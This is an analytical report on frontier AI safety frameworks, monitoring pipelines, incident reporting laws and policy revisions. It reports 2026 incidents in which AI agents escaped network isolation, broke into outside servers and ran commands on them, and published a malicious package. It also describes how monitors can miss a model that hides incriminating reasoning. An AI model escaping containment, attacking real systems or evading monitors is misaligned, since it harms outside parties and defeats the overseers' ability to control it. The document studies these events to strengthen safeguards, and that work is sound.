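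The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that people began reviewing it three minutes later. They stopped the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI considered the event less severe than the earlier ones, but again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time until 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reasonably concluded that the upgrades made after July had been insufficient.

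Still, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, whereas it had detected the break-in eight days after it began. Stopping the model now took longer than detecting the escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed, which would explain why the run continued well past the 30 minutes the company allows for its most severe alerts.

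In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts output if it goes down itself. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. For one kind of event, no decision is needed, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet.

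That rule appears in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's 18 November account of its safeguards. The account, summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. During internal use, employees use the model outside isolation, where it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour, along with classifiers and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates patterns across accounts, which may reveal misuse that no single conversation would show.

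OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines include investigations of past misbehaviour. If OpenAI follows its own proposal, an unexplained near miss could hold up the next run, which would give researchers a strong reason to find the cause.

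Opinions differ on how new the underlying problem was. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents, while Chen blamed both missing controls and unexpectedly fast progress. The record from May to July supports the experts on at least one point. The agents found previously unknown flaws, but people had noticed their behaviour weeks earlier and could have acted on it without new technology.

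### Anthropic's four incidents

Axios also notes that Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. In each, a Claude model got into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. In one, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it.

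A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, so these models did not have to break out. The testers had also told them they were in a simulation. Investigators could easily have corrected the setting, made a note to check it next time, and stopped there.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) went further and judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real, but gave it too little weight and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. The judgement seems right, although believing what testers say is a more forgivable mistake than knowingly attacking a stranger.

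The cases also show a weakness in such tests. Telling a model that nothing is real removes much of its reason to be careful, so the isolation has to work. Before each run, a developer can use a simple program to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and cancel the run if it succeeds. The developer should also instruct the model to stop and report if it finds signs of a real system. The program guards against configuration errors and the instruction against reckless behavior by the model, so the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

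### Why most alarms are false

Once a developer monitors everything, it has to deal with the alarms. Suppose a model runs 10 million sessions and 10 of them are harmful. A detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The share of its alerts that are real is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}990} \approx \frac{9.9}{10{,}010} \approx 0.1\%$$

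or about one in 1,000. At ten minutes an alert, staff would spend nearly 1,700 hours finding ten sessions, and after the first few hundred false alarms they would probably stop reading carefully. A perfect detection rate would hardly help, because the harmless sessions are so numerous. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about one alert in 100 real.

Staged review reduces false alarms while keeping compute use manageable. A detector that needs little compute checks every session, and reviewers that need more look only at what it flags. Suppose a second model catches 95% of the harmful sessions that reach it and passes on 2% of the harmless ones, and an investigating agent then catches 95% of the remaining harmful sessions and passes on 5% of the remaining harmless ones. Together, they would catch about 90% of the harmful sessions the detector flags and pass on 0.1% of the harmless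 ones it flags.

| After this stage | Sessions left | Harmful sessions among them | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cheap detector | 10,010 | 9.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Second model | 209 | 9.4 | 1 in 22 |
| Investigating agent | 19 | 8.9 | about 1 in 2 |

People now have 19 cases to examine instead of 10,010. A pause rule like OpenAI's also becomes practical, since it would cause at most about ten needless pauses instead of 10,000. If the second model uses as much computing as the session it reviews, running it on every session would double the computing used, but running it only on flagged sessions adds 0.1%.

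In OpenAI's system, probes inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three further layers before a human response: a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

Each stage also loses some real cases. In the example, review reduces the harmful sessions caught from 9.9 to 8.9, and a session that the first detector misses never reaches the better reviewers. The figures also assume that the stages' mistakes are independent. If a model has learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, every reviewer that relies on that reasoning may miss the same session. Random checks of unflagged sessions will rarely find a one-in-a-million event, so a developer learns more by planting known bad sessions and counting how many go undetected. OpenAI's tests on recorded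 incidents and simulated attacks serve this purpose.

None of this excuses the decision of 27 June. Responders had already investigated that alert and found that it was real.

### Fixing an attack after it appears

A developer can try to block each new attack soon after it appears, rather than trying to block every attack in advance. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Rapid Response*. They took a single example of each kind of jailbreak, had a language model write many similar ones, and used these to update the defences. Their best method, which retrained a classifier that screens users' requests, cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of attack and more than 15 for variants unlike those it had seen.

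Developers have since combined rapid response with other safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection against biological misuse. Its report describes using newly discovered jailbreaks to generate synthetic ones, then training a new classifier on them. The classifiers also screened conversations in real time, so the company was not relying only on fixing jailbreaks after they were discovered.

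Rapid response is enough only if the developer notices the attack, the fix covers its variants, and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. Suppose a new jailbreak produces 40 harmful answers a day and the developer takes six days to notice and fix it, allowing 240 harmful answers. That is tolerable if the answers are insulting messages, for which the developer can apologise. But if each answer has a one in 10,000 chance of enabling a mass killing, the chance of at least one mass killing is about 2.4%. Responding within a day would reduce it to 0.4%, which is still far too high, and a later update cannot delete instructions that somebody has already saved.

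Speed is a similar problem when the model itself acts. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC. By 16:07 they were running commands on the company's servers. A response as fast as September's, which took just under three hours in total, could have prevented the commands but not the first extraction. Future agents may leave even less time to respond.

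Rapid response also works less well against an agent that keeps looking for another route. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and the agents had found another by 8 July. For fast or irreversible harms, a developer therefore needs to set limits beforehand and have automatic stops that trigger before anyone has diagnosed the problem. Rapid response is best for common, minor misuse, where it can save a lot of effort.

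### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act both require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. Under the EU act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, sets more exact deadlines for the first report.

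| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

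California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. An incident without actual harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it, and it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in doesn't qualify, because nobody was hurt and the models were in a hacking test. The break-in fits the EU code's category of cybersecurity breaches much better.

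In both places the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets a later deadline. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, a day after making the connection. OpenAI (2026) left the May observations and the June alert out of that first statement, and they became public only with the August report. Early notice helps other companies protect themselves, but they need the later account to learn from the developer's decisions.

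OpenAI handles these duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries are useful because the public would otherwise know little about models that companies never release.

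Neither set of rules would clearly have required a report on 27 June, when the agents had done no known damage outside OpenAI. Such near misses still become public mainly when a company chooses to disclose them. OpenAI has promised to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, have no fixed deadline.

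## Reviewing and revising the framework

An incident may show that staff ignored a good rule, but if it shows that the rule was wrong or missing, the developer has to change the framework itself. METR lists a promise to update the policy over time among the common elements of company frameworks. Revising a framework well is difficult because a company can use the same process to remove a rule that has become inconvenient.

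### A review procedure

A framework needs fixed review dates, because people can always put off a review that is left to their judgement. The right interval depends on the speed of progress. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews, 2.8-fold between half-yearly ones and 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. OpenAI committed in 2025 to reviewing its framework at least once a year, which is probably too infrequent for any part that depends on test scores.

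Very frequent reviews can be less thorough. Anthropic at first tested its models every three months, then switched to every six months in October 2024 because the shorter schedule had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A developer could compromise by checking its forecasts, thresholds and tests every quarter and reconsidering the whole document once a year.

Some events should force an early review, and the developer should list them in advance:

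- a model passes a warning level earlier than the forecast range allowed
- a safeguard fails or an agent acts outside its task, at this company or another
- red teaming turns up a harm that is missing from the framework
- a test stops separating strong models from weak ones
- staff cannot agree on what a rule means, or cannot meet it

Anthropic had several cases of the last kind in its first year. In 2024 it published a list in which it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, replacing a specified test without updating the policy, and leaving out some basic elicitation techniques. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin in scale that the policy required. These failures were small, and few companies publish such a list. But in three of the four cases the remedy included changing the policy, which is a reason to have somebody outside the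 team check each change.

Before drafting a revision, reviewers should test the existing framework against what has happened since it was published. For each important development, they should ask whether the framework named the risk, set a threshold for it and required a safeguard at the time the harm could occur. Someone who did not write the framework should choose the developments, because its writers will tend to remember the ones they foresaw.

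The developer then publishes a change log giving the old wording, the new wording, the reason, and whether the change makes the requirement stricter or looser. Stricter rules can apply at once, but looser ones should wait, perhaps for three months, and should never apply to a model already in testing. A determined company could still weaken its framework, but it could not quietly change a rule to let a particular model through.

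Finally, outsiders should review the result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) usefully bars reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, gives them a nearly unredacted report, and lets them publish their criticisms. However, a full review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request one. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether those procedures reduced risk.

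### The 2025 frameworks against the events of 2026

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the April version of its framework, Anthropic the May version and Google DeepMind the September version. Three developments in 2026 provide a test of these versions: OpenAI's Astra reached the company's highest cyber threshold, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during tests, and Vaid's experiments showed cheating spreading from agent to agent. All three concern what models do before or apart from public release, so the last column covers safeguards during internal testing.

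| Development | Framework | Named the risk? | Set a threshold? | Required a safeguard during internal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model can attack hardened systems unaided | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the details did not exist yet |
| | Anthropic | Yes, as an area to study | No | None specific to cyber |
| | Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Safety case only for models with advanced AI research abilities |
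| A model breaks into real systems during a test | OpenAI | Partly | Partly | Only for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| | Anthropic | In general terms | No | Access controls and monitoring, aimed at misuse |
| | Google DeepMind | In general terms | Indirectly, through its AI research levels | Safety case only for models with advanced AI research abilities |
| Cheating spreads among agents | OpenAI | No | No | None specific to it |
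| | Anthropic | No | No | None specific to it |
| | Google DeepMind | No | No | None specific to it |

The frameworks did best on hacking ability, although Anthropic had put off the difficult task of setting a threshold for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a model that could discover chains of unknown flaws or run large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Anthropic held off partly because this ability might also help defenders, and it planned to keep studying the question and set a threshold in a later version.

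The next major version, in February 2026, did not mention cyber operations. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's small simulated network. Anthropic still recognized the danger and limited access to Mythos, but it did so outside its own framework. Reviewers who had tested the February draft against the trend in hacking scores would have had a good chance of noticing the omission.

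OpenAI came surprisingly close to anticipating break-ins. It warned in its entry for the High level in cybersecurity that a skilled, autonomous model might get around sandboxing (isolation in a closed environment) or monitoring, and so damage the company's ability to track every other risk. It also suggested "canary evaluations" in an appendix. In these tests, a model tries to get past deliberately weakened copies of the security controls, and if it succeeds, the company has reason to worry about the real ones.

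But the appendix offered only examples. The binding requirement covered large-scale internal deployment, and a hacking test is arguably not a deployment. OpenAI could also bring a model under the framework during development, but only if its forecasts suggested a severe risk. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as reported by Constantin. When a safeguard depends on a forecast of the model's ability, it fails if the forecast is too low. It would be safer to contain and monitor every agent in a hacking test by default, and require a written reason for any exception.

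Anthropic required access controls and monitoring during safety testing for models under its stricter safeguards. It had designed these measures to stop people from misusing a model to make weapons, and they would probably not have caught the configuration error behind its four incidents.

None of the three companies had listed the spread of cheating as a risk. The nearest entry was OpenAI's research category on undermining safeguards, which includes a model colluding with the models that oversee it, but an agent can copy a teammate's shortcut without colluding with anyone. A capability threshold would also cover this risk poorly, because how often agents cheated in the experiments depended heavily on what they could see of one another's work. Requiring developers to test agents in groups before using them in groups would cover it better.

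### How much three cases can show

All three frameworks clearly named one of the three developments. If the developments were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share that such frameworks name would be about 1% to 91%, which provides almost no information.

They are also not a random sample, because they were chosen after the fact from among the best-known events of the year. Two of them involve the same skill, and the third is a laboratory result that harmed nobody. The companies borrowed from one another's frameworks, so the nine rows amount to far fewer than nine independent results. The table also leaves out risks that the companies named but that did not occur, so it cannot show how much effort they spent on false alarms.

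The sample is small, but it is enough to disprove the claim that the existing categories were sufficient. The companies had written their rules mainly for release, and the incidents happened earlier. Only one row in nine has a safeguard that clearly applied during internal testing. This finding is based on the wording of the frameworks, so it does not need a large sample.

A developer that wanted a rate could keep the same table for several years and decide in advance which kinds of cases to include. For example, it might include every incident that any developer has to report to a government and every new risk that its own red team confirms.

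### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to tell whether a revision adapts a framework or weakens it. In 2023, the company described the first version as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined the second and third levels in some detail but left the fourth and above largely blank, planning to fill them in as it learned more.

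This had some good results. Anthropic (2026) reports that it built better classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons because it had to meet the third level, and that it put all the safeguards into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong protection against theft by governments, for example, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

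In exchange, it added two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. The company calls these goals ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as binding. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it is going ahead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report. It also lists reasons its analysis might be wrong, such as a sudden change in what models can do as they get larger.

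### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's first reason is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot argue that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and stronger models are available before such studies end.

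The company also says that governments have acted more slowly than it hoped and that it could not meet some of the higher standards alone. RAND, for instance, considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The most important reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is possible, but every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. The argument also assumes that a pause would not influence anyone else. A leading company that gave up revenue because its own model was too dangerous might well persuade governments to act.

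Anthropic's defenders also make an argument about incentives. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have led to expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Events earlier that month support this point. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

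The timing may show that the old threshold no longer worked, or that Anthropic removed a requirement just as it was about to apply. But Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its decision, which suggests it was not simply trying to avoid the work.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics of the rewrite felt that Anthropic had broken a promise, though the promise had always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it to a clause in the first version that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protection.

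That defence is weak, because the exception was in a footnote and the commitment was in the opening summary. Williams and Freund note that many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Anthropic also recalls that, when it wrote the policy, it expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and it could have said so in the summary. The charge is fair as a complaint about how the company presented its promise, though Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in place.

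Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought the company could keep its commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought it more honest than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company was producing in such a structured way.

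They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. They also worry that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their frameworks without offering anything in return. They think Anthropic could have made more firm promises without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models.

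The roadmap has produced at least one clear result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its goal of finding ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. It met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties held between April and September. A specific goal with a date is easier to check than a promise of "acceptable" risk. But Anthropic judged its own success, and companies naturally prefer goals they expect to reach.

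### What changed in each version

The February rewrite got most of the attention, but the smaller revisions also tightened the policy in some places and loosened it in others. The last column is a judgement based on Anthropic's change log.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced prespecified tests and the sixfold buffer with a general argument that a model is far enough below a threshold | More flexible, but harder to check |
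| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the implied promise to pause; added the roadmap and risk reports | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause | Little change |
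| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; reduced access to unredacted reports; required the company to disclose each redaction | Mixed |

Version 2.2, for example, narrowed Anthropic's security standard in the same month the company first had to meet it, a change that a waiting period would have exposed. The company's explanation is plausible, since a terrorist would more likely trick a public model than recruit an employee to steal one. But outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic would have made the same change a year earlier, with no deadline approaching.

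The change in version 3.4 is more technical and may matter more. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if AI systems normally improve ninefold a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

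In July Anthropic clarified that the second condition isn't met if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. It reasons that a steady trend is likely to stay steady, which makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway acceleration. But crossing this threshold also triggers compulsory outside review, and Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply only to models that have crossed it. The narrower definition therefore postpones these protections.

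Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December. Two days earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement weakens the fear that Anthropic would never pause once it had dropped the commitment. But without a published rule setting conditions for the pause, outsiders cannot tell what would have to change before it ends.

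### Adjusting to rivals

Both companies let their rivals' behaviour affect their own safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets it relax safeguards after a rival's release, but only under certain conditions, including a public announcement. The framework can also lead to a similar result less visibly, because OpenAI's internal advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce how much this affected its decision.

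Anthropic's current rules mostly have the opposite effect. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match them and delay if necessary. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that costs about the same, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

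Anthropic has made no promise to delay in the most likely case, where several companies are close together and some have weak or unknown safeguards. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By then the public text was sixteen months old, and Axios reported that most of it dated from 2023. OpenAI had committed to a yearly review, which it may have carried out without changing anything. If so, OpenAI missed the main problem, which was that the framework still had no detailed safeguards for a Critical model a few months before the company had such a model.

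A revision in 2025 may also have made the events of that summer harder to manage. OpenAI's 2023 draft had promised yearly safety drills, but the revision de-emphasised them in favour of continuous red teaming. Red teaming tests whether a safeguard holds, while a drill tests whether people know what to do when it fails, such as whom to call and how to find every running copy of a model. OpenAI had difficulty with both of these tasks in July.

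It is also unclear who was responsible for the framework at the time. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

The new version does not seem to have appeared by early December. Parts of what it might contain are already public, such as the safeguards OpenAI required for Astra and the protections it described in November. In September OpenAI also said it was working on a framework to codify its guidelines for training runs. These cover much of what the 2025 framework lacked, but they are separate announcements, and a reader can't easily tell which parts bind the company. OpenAI could have published a short interim amendment with the Critical safeguards it was already using and finished the full rewrite later.

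### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require large developers to keep a framework up to date. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Duty | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |
| Early review | The developer sets its own triggers | When there are reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, or that the company is not following it |
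| Record of changes | Publish a material change and the reasons within 30 days | Keep a change log with reasons and give the AI Office the updated framework |
| Risks to cover | A fixed list of catastrophic risks | Four named risks, plus any others that the developer identifies |
| Search for unrecorded risks | No | Partly |

California law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. A developer can comply fully without looking for harms outside the list. The law does cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight,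 which the 2025 frameworks handled poorly.

The EU code goes further. A company that signs it must list risks that could arise from its model beyond the four the code names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The company's tests must include open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected behaviour. This is the closest either set of rules comes to requiring a search for new risks. But the tests are meant to improve understanding of risks the company has already identified, so a company could run them conscientiously and never look for a new category.

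OpenAI meets both sets of rules through its Frontier Governance Framework. It will assess that document at least once a year, taking into account incidents elsewhere in the industry, and publish a log of important changes within 30 days. It keeps a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in documents other than its Responsible Scaling Policy. As a result, the legal rules on revision mainly protect the minimum commitments, and both companies can change their more ambitious commitments more freely.

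New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. There appears to be no equivalent federal law yet. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still proposing principles for AI legislation, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for "harmonized frameworks for frontier lab transparency and accountability".
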